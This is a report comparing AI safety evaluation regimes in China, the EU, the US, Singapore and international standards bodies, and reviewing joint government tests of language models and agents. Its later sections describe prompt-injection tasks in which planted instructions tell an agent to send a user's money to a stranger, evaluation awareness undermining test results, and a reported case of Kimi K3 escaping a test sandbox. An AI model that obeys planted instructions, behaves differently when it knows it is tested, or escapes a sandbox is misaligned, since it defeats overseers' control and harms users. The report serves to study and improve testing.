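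The Network's shared rules do not cover how to interpret results, and this gap may prove harder to fix. Two governments could both find that a model solves 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and still disagree about whether it is too dangerous to release. The Network has no common threshold for this, and its members may not want one, because it would turn a measurement into a policy decision.

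### Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Singapore has gone further than the Network in explaining how to test a complete product. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's digital regulator, publishes the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The kit covers applications such as chatbots, which combine a model with company documents, filters and other software. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) adapts the kit's process.

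To test a shop's customer-service assistant that can issue refunds, for example, an evaluator first works out what could go wrong and how serious it would be. The assistant might invent a refund policy, pay the wrong customer or claim to have sent money when it hasn't. The evaluator then builds a test environment that matches the real one, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, but without access to real accounts. Testing the model alone would miss errors that come from the filters or the payment software.

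The test questions should represent what customers ask, cover the possible failures and include different ways of asking, both honest and malicious. Singapore AISI recommends scoring the outcome as well as the steps that led to it. For a refund, the evaluator would check the amount, whether the assistant used the payment tool correctly and whether it described its actions accurately. If the shop requires a fixed order of steps, the evaluator should check the order too. If the agent may choose its own steps, that check would penalise a correct result reached in another way.

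Singapore AISI offers two ways to set a pass mark when no universal standard exists. Some failures, such as revealing another customer's data, are unacceptable however rarely they happen, so the company has to fix every case and test again. For less serious failures, the evaluator can compare the assistant with its previous version, with human staff or with similar products. The second method is practical, but a product could pass only because its competitors are bad.

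Tests tailored to one organisation are hard to compare with other organisations' tests, as with NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework. Singapore AISI acknowledges this and lists shared reporting standards as an unsolved problem. The process could still make each test reproducible if the evaluator keeps a working copy of the test environment.

The Network mentions Singapore's Moonshot software, alongside Britain's Inspect, as a way to run tests with standard code and logs. Singapore's IMDA has a separate governance framework for AI agents.

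In October 2024, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red teaming, which means looking for ways to make a system misbehave. Red teaming is one of the subjects the Network's document excludes. Red-teaming results are hard to reproduce because a good red team changes its attacks as it learns. A second team with the same guide but more skill or time will probably find more failures. To check the first team's findings, the second team would need the exact prompts that worked and would have to try them several times on the same version of the system.

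South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to identify, assess and reduce the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. As with the state laws in California and New York, this duty does not by itself make tests repeatable. Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote the technology and sets no penalties.

### International standards

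China and Western countries write standards together in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee of the two main international standards organisations. The committee first met in April 2018. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, so China can participate without an institute in the Network. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were due to attend the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore, including delegates from the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

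As of November 2024, the committee had an American chair and its joint group on testing had two British leaders, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). A Chinese expert led the group on computational methods. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, counts more than 100 registered Chinese experts. By December 2025, they had led six published standards and were leading five more.

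The committee's testing standards are at different stages:

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Applying general software-testing standards to AI | Published November 2025 |
| 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Final draft, 2026 |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Project registered April 2025 |
| TS 42119-8 | Testing generative AI that takes and produces text | Working draft |
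| TS 4213 | Measuring how well a model classifies things | Published 2022, successor in development |

TS 42119-2 follows a risk-based approach (ISO, 2025). A tester starts with the risks of a particular AI system and uses them to choose methods from an existing series of software-testing standards. This gives testers in different countries a common way to plan their work. But testers who follow the same standard can still run entirely different tests, for example if a Chinese tester considers politically sensitive answers the main risk and an American tester considers hacking the main risk.

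The third part of the series covers ways to check a system, including formal methods (mathematical proofs about how a system behaves), simulation and evaluation, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (2026). The part on red teaming will include definitions, possible attacks and methods for planning and running an exercise, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). Two standards in the series also refer to AI benchmarks from the organisation MLCommons. This could eventually bring laboratories closer to using the same test questions.

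The most relevant draft for language models is TS 42119-8, which Singapore proposed and which covers benchmarking and red teaming. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard for testing generative AI and says it will make results more reproducible and comparable.

The proposal's description suggests a more modest effect. It specifies what a good assessment should cover but does not set technical details such as a minimum number of prompts, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, the project page from the British standards body BSI. One laboratory could use 100 prompts and another 10,000, and the first would be much more likely to miss a rare failure. The standard could still help if it makes both laboratories report how many prompts they used. ISO lists the draft at an early stage, so experts may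 add more detail.

### What China proposes, and what it adopts

Two of the five projects that China was leading in December 2025 directly concern risk or measurement. One is the successor to TS 4213, which China also led. It covers several ordinary machine-learning tasks, including classification. A standard is useful even for these tasks, because the choice of measure can change the result. Suppose 10 of 100 payments are fraudulent, and a model catches eight of them but wrongly flags two honest payments. It classifies 96 per cent of the payments correctly but finds only 80 per cent of the frauds. Without a standard, one laboratory could report the first figure as "performance" and another could report the second.

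The other project, TS 25568, gives guidance on the risks of generative AI. Experts from Alibaba Cloud who contribute to it have also been drafting a Chinese national standard on the same subject. SESEC reports that they borrowed the international framework but expected to change its technical specifications so much that the Chinese version would not count as an adoption, even a modified one. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard first. Chinese and European companies might therefore use similar headings in their risk assessments but apply quite different criteria.

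China had already done something similar with GB/T 46347-2025, a standard on managing AI risk. Its description of the process comes from an ISO standard, but it has its own model for grading risks. Such differences need not be a sign of hostility, since the EU and the United States also write requirements for their own laws. But they mean that a country's work on an international standard is weak evidence that its companies will follow that standard.

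The Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42 belongs to TC28, while the main safety tests come from a separate committee, TC260. Agreement in SC 42 may therefore have little effect on the tests that matter most to China's internet regulator. Yang Lei, of the institute that runs the mirror committee, described a shift towards a "closed-loop" AI industry, in which China develops its own chips, models and testing methods.

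### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers from China and the West have found it easier to agree on what still needs work. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), which was drafted after a meeting in May. They include people from Alibaba, Huawei, Shanghai AI Lab and the state institute CAICT, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British institute and the EU AI Office. No one from CAISI is listed.

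No government signed the report, and the contributors took part as individuals whose views may differ from their employers'. The report therefore does not commit Beijing or Washington to anything, but it is evidence that experts on both sides see the same scientific problems.

The report calls for better documentation and reproducibility of benchmarks, and for safety tests in many languages. For agents, it recommends that evaluators record the system version, environment, task, elicitation method and criteria for success. It also recommends that they state the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk. For instance, an agent's break-in to a simulated network is evidence of a real danger only if the simulation resembles networks that people use. The recommendation to state these assumptions goes beyond the Network's document, which does not cover interpretation.

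Casper and Mindermann also stress that a reassuring result can prove little. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower limit on the worst a model can do. One competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems. Results are also harder to trust when a model can recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. When Apollo Research tested a Claude 4.6 model, its outputs mentioned the testing so often that Apollo concluded the results could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

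The report names certain risk evaluations and verification methods as areas where rivals could cooperate without losing much competitive advantage. It also calls for secure facilities where an evaluator could test a model without seeing its parameters, and without the developer seeing which tests were run. Researchers know how to build parts of such a system, but they have not settled how much access each kind of test needs.

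## Where do Chinese and Western requirements differ in practice?

A developer that launched the same model in China, the European Union and the United States would face requirements that barely overlap. The Chinese regulator would want to know how often the model gives unacceptable answers, while the EU AI Office would ask whether it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The US federal government could not demand any evidence.

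### One model in three systems

A hypothetical company has trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, enough for the EU to presume systemic risk. The model can write software and use a browser, and the company wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot.

In China, a company's duties depend more on the chatbot it offers than on the underlying model. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, explains in The Indian Express that the rules apply once a company offers generative AI to people in mainland China. If its chatbot could shape public opinion, the company must also file with the CAC before launch. It has to show how it sampled its training data and how people judged at least 1,000 of the model's answers. The pass mark is 90 per cent of answers containing none of the 31 listed risks. Under the Standardization Administration of China's assessment method, a single missing result makes that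 part of the assessment "non-compliant". The file doesn't show whether the model can break into a network.

The AI Office would ask about that. METR's example safety framework (2025) lists cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control and harmful manipulation as the four main risks. The developer adds any others that its model poses. For each risk, it defines tiers of capability, describes the safeguards for each tier and explains how it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It also estimates when its models may reach a higher tier. Our company might report that the model solved 14 of 40 hacking tasks, or 35 per cent with a standard error of 7.5 points, and then argue that its safeguards are strong enough for a model at that level.

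In the United States, the company could launch without showing the federal government anything. If it had an agreement with CAISI, it might give CAISI a version with fewer safeguards to test. California would require a published safety framework and a summary of the risk assessment.

| | China | European Union | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A public service, its training data and the model's unfiltered answers | A general-purpose model | A model, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
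| Risks covered | 31 content risks | Four main systemic risks, plus any others the developer identifies | No fixed list |
| Pass mark | 90% qualified rate | None; the developer sets out what is acceptable | None |
| Who tests | The company; third parties and regulators may check | The developer and usually outside evaluators; the AI Office may test too | The developer; CAISI if the developer agrees |
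| When | Before launch and after important updates | Before release and as the model changes | Before or after release, by agreement |
| Elicitation | Not required | Required under the code | Recommended |
| Uncertainty | Minimum sample sizes, no interval | Part of showing that a result is valid | Standard error or interval recommended |
| Publication | Not required | Full report goes to the AI Office only | Not required |
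| Legal force | Filing is binding, GB/T 45654 is recommended | Article 55 is binding, the code is voluntary | Voluntary |

The difference in elicitation probably matters most for comparing results. A refusal to write malware counts towards the Chinese qualified rate, but an evaluator who runs a hacking test for the EU has to find out whether the model could have written it, by rewording the request or getting a version that refuses less. The Chinese test leaves the model's trained refusals in place but removes the filters, so the qualified rate doesn't measure the finished product's safety either.

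If the company published the model's parameters but offered no chatbot, its duties would change. Zhao notes that releasing parameters may not clearly count as providing a service to the public in China. The EU's duties would remain because they apply to the model. CAISI could download the model and test it without asking anyone, as it did with GLM-5.2.

The Chinese system can delay chatbot releases. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, Outlook India reports.

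Outsiders see little of the evidence in any of the three systems. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and US federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either. Z.ai used to publish a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, which was a useful source for outsiders who wanted to check the model's hacking skills. It later took the list down and says it will publish future findings through state databases.

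### What a fixed pass mark does

A model passes the manual check in China if at least 900 of 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable. Let $q$ be its true qualified rate, meaning the share of acceptable answers among all those the test could have sampled. The chance of passing is then

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=900}^{1000} \binom{1000}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{1000-k}$$

The formula adds up the chances of getting exactly 900 acceptable answers, exactly 901, and so on up to 1,000. The model must also pass an automated check on at least 1,000 questions. The third column below assumes that the two samples are independent and that the software classifies answers as people would.

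| True qualified rate | Passes the manual check | Passes both checks | Two laboratories reach different verdicts on the manual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 1% | 5% |
| 89% | 17% | 3% | 28% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% | 50% |
| 91% | 88% | 77% | 22% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% | 2% |

A model with a true rate of 90 per cent passes the manual check about half the time, one at 89 per cent about one time in six, and one at 92 per cent almost always. If the company used a bank of only 2,000 questions and the model answered each one the same way every time, results would vary less between samples because each sample would cover half the bank. A model at 89 per cent would then pass about one time in eleven.

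The last column shows that a verdict can be much harder to reproduce than a score. Two laboratories that test a model with a true rate of 90 per cent will usually get scores within a point or two of each other, but half the time one will pass the model and the other will fail it. If a Chinese and a foreign laboratory compared only their verdicts, they could easily suspect each other of bad work.

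Sample size and repeated attempts also affect whether a model passes. With 10,000 answers, a model at 89 per cent would almost never pass and one at 91 per cent almost always would, so a company with a slightly substandard model has a reason to sample only the minimum of 1,000 answers. If it also drew a new sample after every failure, its model at 89 per cent would have a better than even chance of passing the manual check within four attempts. A regulator therefore needs to know about the failed attempts.

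A laboratory following NIST's draft guidance would report 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 as 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 88.1 to 91.9. A second laboratory could then check whether its own score is compatible with this result, and readers could see that the true rate may well be below 90 per cent. The interval doesn't determine whether the company may launch the chatbot.

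A pass mark gives a definite answer, which helps an authority that has to process many services and treat them alike. Companies also know in advance what they have to achieve. But a pass/fail result does not distinguish a model that scores 90.1 per cent from one that scores 99.9 per cent. An interval is better for comparing models, following one model over time, or checking another laboratory's work.

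A regulator could combine the two by requiring the whole interval to lie above 90 per cent. A model would then need 918 acceptable answers out of 1,000, and one with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would pass only about 3 per cent of the time. But some models with true rates slightly above 90 per cent would also fail.

A mark based on an average works well for frequent, limited harms, such as insults or wrong advice, but poorly for rare disasters. A model that gave working instructions for a biological weapon in one answer out of 1,000 would have a qualified rate of 99.9 per cent. The EU's approach can deal with that case because the developer must address each risk separately. Its weakness is that two developers with the same test result could draw different lines between acceptable and unacceptable.

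### *Ānquán* and the lists of risks

*Ānquán* (安全) can mean safety (preventing accidents) or security (preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage), and the right translation isn't always obvious. For example, GB/T 45654 calls for companies to keep the computers that train a model separate from those that run it. CSET translates the name of this provision as "Model Environment Security" in the main text and "Model Environment Safety" in the appendix.

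The Chinese term *ānquán*, often translated as "safety", could cause confusion in talks. If two governments agreed to exchange results from "AI safety tests", the Chinese side could reasonably send scores for political content, evidence about data leaks or a study of loss of control, because *ānquán* covers all of them. An agreement would be clearer if it named what the tests measure, such as how often a model complies with requests for malware.

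The table compares the Chinese list with the four risks in METR's example.

| Risk in GB/T 45654 | Closest Western frontier risk | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting terrorism; endangering someone's health | Weapons | Partial: both could catch an answer with dangerous instructions |
| False and harmful information | Harmful manipulation | Partial: the Chinese test judges the answer, not its effect on people |
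| Discrimination, privacy, intellectual property | None of the four | Western countries deal with these mainly in other laws |
| Subversion of state power, separatism, harm to the national image | None | None |
| No equivalent among the 31 | Cyber offence as a capability; loss of control | None |

Only three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting subversion, inciting separatism or undermining national unity, and endangering national security or harming the national image. The last combines national security, which concerns every government, with national image, which Western frontier lists leave out. Political content is more prominent in the test than in the list of risks, because the question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of these three risks but only 20 on privacy.

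### Does China test only content, and the West only catastrophe?

The scored safety tests in China's GB/T 45654 deal almost entirely with content. But the standard also requires companies to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), audit open-source components and monitor for attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the model's input. The assessor checks most of this by reading records, which can show that a company has a procedure for finding backdoors but not how many it would miss.

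The claim is less true of Chinese policy. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework combined the Communist Party's focus on information content with growing concern about misuse of open-source models and loss of control. In the preface to the third edition, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will escape human foresight and control. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times.

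China's government worries about far more than content, but its other concerns have produced few binding tests, and the safety scores it expects from companies are still about content. Zhao points out that the framework asks developers to validate safety during training but gives no independent evaluator a legal right to continuing access.

China's list of AI risks is also broader than the American one. A commentary in OhmyNews argues that the third edition covers all the catastrophic risks that American politicians discuss and adds others, including ideological security, cognitive warfare and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. It concludes that Americans define AI risk by how powerful a model is, while China regulates what AI does. This describes the emphasis fairly, though China's interest in self-improving models shows that it also cares about how powerful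 models are.

Western testing covers more than catastrophic risks. The EU's rules for the most capable models focus mainly on catastrophe, but even there, harmful manipulation can include harms well short of a disaster, and other parts of the AI Act cover uses such as hiring. American evaluations are broader. NIST's draft guidance applies to benchmarks on any subject, and CAISI spent much of its assessment of GLM-5.2 on science, mathematics and software. CAISI has also tested political content, giving Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score". No American law attaches a consequence to that score, while a Chinese company whose model gives too many politically unacceptable answers may not get its service approved.

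Outlook India reports that Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. The texts support this claim for experts and policy papers, but the tests that companies have to run differ much more.

### How a November 2026 report scores 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) tries to compare how prepared countries are for the risks of advanced AI. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Researchers at Chinese universities and institutes wrote the paper with conference staff. Contributors came from companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and European organisations including the British Standards Institution, but none came from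 an American AI developer. The conference attributes the findings to the writing group, not to itself.

The group used public information up to 31 August 2026 to grade each country on 22 indicators, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D (lowest). It counts an S or an A as a "relatively stable" arrangement, and it doesn't combine the grades into country scores or rankings. The results for the indicators closest to testing are below. Where the report gives only percentages, the numbers are calculated from them.

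| Indicator | Countries with S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Taking part in international bodies, standards and protocol sharing | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Independent verification and compliance review | 10 |
| Benchmarks and evaluation datasets | 8 to 11 |
| Red teaming, system-level tests and audits | at most 9 |
| Mutual recognition of certificates and cross-border enforcement | at most 7 |
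| Limits on risky deployments | 5 |

The highest number is the least informative about protocol sharing, because a country can get an A on that indicator without ever having shared a protocol. The country must take part in multilateral AI governance, for example at the UN, and be a participating member of SC 42, the international standards committee for AI. It then needs only one of three things: membership of a specialist safety body, participation in joint evaluations or shared protocols, or hosting an international AI conference. China would apparently qualify through its annual AI conference in Shanghai, even though it is outside the Network.

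The rubric mostly measures whether an arrangement exists, not how good it is. A country can get an A for benchmarks if it maintains a public safety test and runs an official testing platform. To get an S, it needs foreign users of its benchmarks or datasets. None of the indicators covers whether a second laboratory has reproduced a result. The group records "No" whenever it finds no public evidence, so a country that tests models in secret can look like one that doesn't test them.

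Another group could reasonably have chosen different criteria and reached different results. The report recommends that evaluators distinguish a model's harmful capabilities from the risk that remains after safeguards, but none of its indicators measures whether they do. One indicator is met by any safety assessment before deployment, so a Chinese check for banned content and a European test of hacking skills would presumably both count as a "Yes".

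## What happened when governments tested the same models?

Governments have published three joint tests of AI models through the Network. The first was the only one in which several institutes ran the same benchmarks on the same model and compared their scores, which differed by up to 9 percentage points. In the other two, the institutes mostly divided the work, so the results are better evidence about testing methods than about whether a second government would get the same score. China did not take part in any of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no later published exercise as of November 2026.

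| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four main models, all unnamed |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, plus two hacking benchmarks | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language, plus 119 hacking tasks |
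| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each; the UK ran the hacking tests | Singapore; the UK, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tests |
| Can an outsider tell which model got which score? | Yes | No, although both names are public | No |

### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the Network was then called, describes the pilot as a proof of concept. It acknowledges that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for good models. That mattered little, because the institutes wanted to compare methods.

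One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore got a score of 89.9 per cent and the United States 96.4. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read transcripts together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Either difference can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. A program that looks for the last number in a reply will pick the wrong one if the model adds a remark containing another number, and a model that reaches the length limit may be cut off before it states its answer.

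After the repair, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent. Its share of wrong answers fell from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, so faults in the test had caused more than half of the errors it first recorded.

A smaller gap remained between the British score of 94.8 ± 0.6 per cent and the American score of 96.4 ± 0.5 per cent. If these margins are standard errors, the difference of 1.6 points is about twice its standard error of 0.8. Chance is an even weaker explanation than this suggests, because both institutes used the same questions. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples and ended only 0.2 points apart, so the British choice of examples may be the cause. The institutes described the results as aligned and reported no test of this.

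The largest gap came from SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about short texts, some of them unanswerable. Its score, called F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct answer that the model gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "It was Marie Curie", two of the model's four words match. Precision is 50 per cent, recall is 100, and F1 is 67. Telling the model to write only the answer would raise F1 to 100 without improving the model's understanding of the text.

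| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The institutes had varied their prompts on purpose, so they knew roughly why their scores differed. But the American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. One more run with the detailed instructions but no reasoning would have helped separate the two effects.

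Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have made the test harder in the other languages. The Network concluded that native speakers should help design such tests, and that institutes should agree on their methods and register experiments beforehand.

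### The multilingual exercise

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 the same prompts in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. An LLM judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people from the participating institutes judged the answers in their own languages.

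Human reviewers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The models did worst on prompts designed to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to these prompts were acceptable.

An outsider would have trouble repeating this. The prompts are public, but the results appear under "Model A" and "Model B". Vij and colleagues also say both models have 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma 2, but the open-weight Mistral Large has more than 100 billion, so a second team could not be sure which version to download.

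In a small test of reproducibility, Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different technical environments. The report's lessons on method give no figure for the effect of the environment. Japan's institute reported that tricks succeeded against one model in 63.7 per cent of attempts in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English, but the Japanese chapter doesn't compare this with Singapore's result for the same prompts. Singapore had also repeated some of its tests in English and Japanese and found the runs "sufficiently consistent", again without giving a figure. All the main results come from a single run.

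The comparison between people and the LLM judge is much better documented. Japan's institute published the full breakdown for 400 prompts.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers that the judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable answers according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

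The judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, so its mistakes all made the models look safer. They also made the two models look more alike, with a gap of 7.5 points in the judge's ratings compared with about 13 in the human ratings. Answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway were the most common reason for disagreement across the exercise.

How often the annotators and the judge disagreed also depends on what counts as a disagreement. For the first model, they disagreed in 40 of 400 cases about whether an answer was acceptable. Including disagreements about whether the answer was a refusal raises the number to 125. Both figures may be too low, because the annotators could see which model had answered and what the judge had decided.

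Human annotators also disagreed with each other. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how an agent might disable copyright protection. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to be useful to a criminal, while the French annotator thought it was detailed enough. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the differences between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

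Translation changed some questions. In English, one prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired, so asking for the full text of *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything. One of the models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, so another laboratory could reproduce that model's Cantonese score exactly and still learn little about how safe the model is in Cantonese.

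According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), only Britain ran the hacking tests. It tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on an internal French benchmark. The model attempted each task ten times, for about 800 samples on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The network's members had learned from the pilot and agreed on the prompts in advance, which saved time afterwards. Outsiders can rerun Cybench but would need France's help to rerun the other benchmark.

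### The agent exercise

In July 2025 the Network published a test of AI agents, in which the United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The part led by Singapore covered fraud and leaks of personal information. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the request was harmless but a careless agent could get it wrong, for instance by confusing two contacts with the same name.

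The agents passed far fewer tests than the chatbots had in the previous exercise. The larger model acted safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 per cent. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so many differences between languages could be due to chance.

A low pass rate also doesn't always mean an agent was dangerous. An agent failed the test if it didn't complete a harmless task, which happened in about 30 per cent of harmless tasks in English. Some failures came from faulty translations of the software tools. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent couldn't find what it was looking for.

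Two LLM judges scored the agents, and their verdicts differed from those of human annotators more often than before, 15 to 36 per cent of the time for one judge and 23 to 41 per cent for the other. Seah and colleagues think that agents are generally harder to judge than chatbots, although they note that the models, risks and languages had also changed. Annotators may also have felt freer to disagree because this time Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off their main sheet.

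Both judges were usually more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. If two governments relied on these judges, a model could look safer in English than in Mandarin even if people would have rated it the same in both. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

France and Korea ran variations on the main test. Korea ran the larger model at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, five times each, and found that temperature had no significant effect on safety. It also compared models of different sizes. Larger models usually did better, but in one pair the larger model did worse on fraud. Korea's institute suggested that the judge might have mislabelled some results, or that size affects an agent's skill and its caution differently, but it did not identify the cause.

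Other members contributed without running a model. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, and Singapore ran the tasks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. It could not determine whether they chose this role. A joint report with nine participants may therefore rest on a single institute's run.

Britain led the second part of the exercise, which was better designed to show what changes a score. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that three members ran the models: the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia. They first ran two models with common settings on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks from the Intercode benchmark, then changed one setting at a time.

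Most changes had surprisingly little effect. Changing the prompt made no significant difference, and neither did removing a tool, perhaps because the agent could do much of the same work with another. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Higher temperatures reduced Model E's success but not Model F's. The testers suspected that other settings caused this difference, because Model F's configuration excluded unlikely words and Model E's did not. They left this question for future work.

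The testers did rule out one plausible cause, a token limit that was too low. Model E had used up its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly changed its success rate because the model was using its tokens unproductively.

In ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model E had both successes and failures on 39 tasks, and Model F did on 45. Two laboratories that made only one attempt per task would therefore often get different results on these tasks, even if their totals were similar. After about five attempts per task, further attempts did not noticeably reduce the uncertainty.

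The analysis can't show how much the results depended on who ran the test, because Seah and colleagues' statistical model includes terms for tokens, tools, prompts and temperature but not for the institute. If one institute ran all the high-temperature tests, any peculiarity of its computers would look like an effect of temperature.

Outsiders can't repeat either part exactly, because the models remain anonymous. Seah and colleagues also give a total of 156 tasks per language, but the numbers for the individual sources add up to 158, so a second team would have to guess which two to leave out. Later in 2025, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adopted the principle that a report should allow others to replicate its results, and theirs falls short of it.

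### The American and British test of Claude

The US and UK institutes also worked together outside the Network to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They published the results in November 2024. The institutes used different protocols. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes them as saying they ran "separate but complementary tests" of biological, hacking and software skills and of safeguards. MLex mentions only American results for biology.

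Dividing the work makes sense when time before a release is short, and two different tests that point to the same conclusion can be more convincing than one test run twice. But if Claude had solved 30 per cent of the American institute's hacking tasks and 50 per cent of the British institute's, nobody could have told whether the two results conflicted. In the pilot, published a day later, the same two institutes got scores more than 9 points apart even on the same questions, mainly because of how they wrote their prompts.

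### Tests of Chinese models

American and British institutes can test many Chinese models without permission because the models are open-weight. CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2 this way, and the matching GPQA Diamond scores for V4 Pro show that a result was reproduced between the American and Chinese sides.

A Chinese laboratory could check how much Z.ai's prompt raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. It could not rerun the tests of American models in CAISI's capability comparison, because those models had their safeguards switched off, so the Chinese government would have to take those results on trust.

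A real-world case gives some support to CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 helps with hacking tasks when nobody states a malicious purpose. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. This was one company's practical choice, with no published protocol, so it is weak evidence of how the models compare in general.

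There is less public evidence about the August 2026 incident in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the British institute's test sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The Reuters report attributes the account to researchers but doesn't give the task, the settings or the number of runs. The number of runs matters because one escape in ten would be alarming, while one in 10,000 might point to a rare fault in the sandbox. To check the result, a second laboratory would need a copy of the sandbox and the logs in addition to K3's parameters, because an escape depends on the sandbox's weaknesses as well as on the model.

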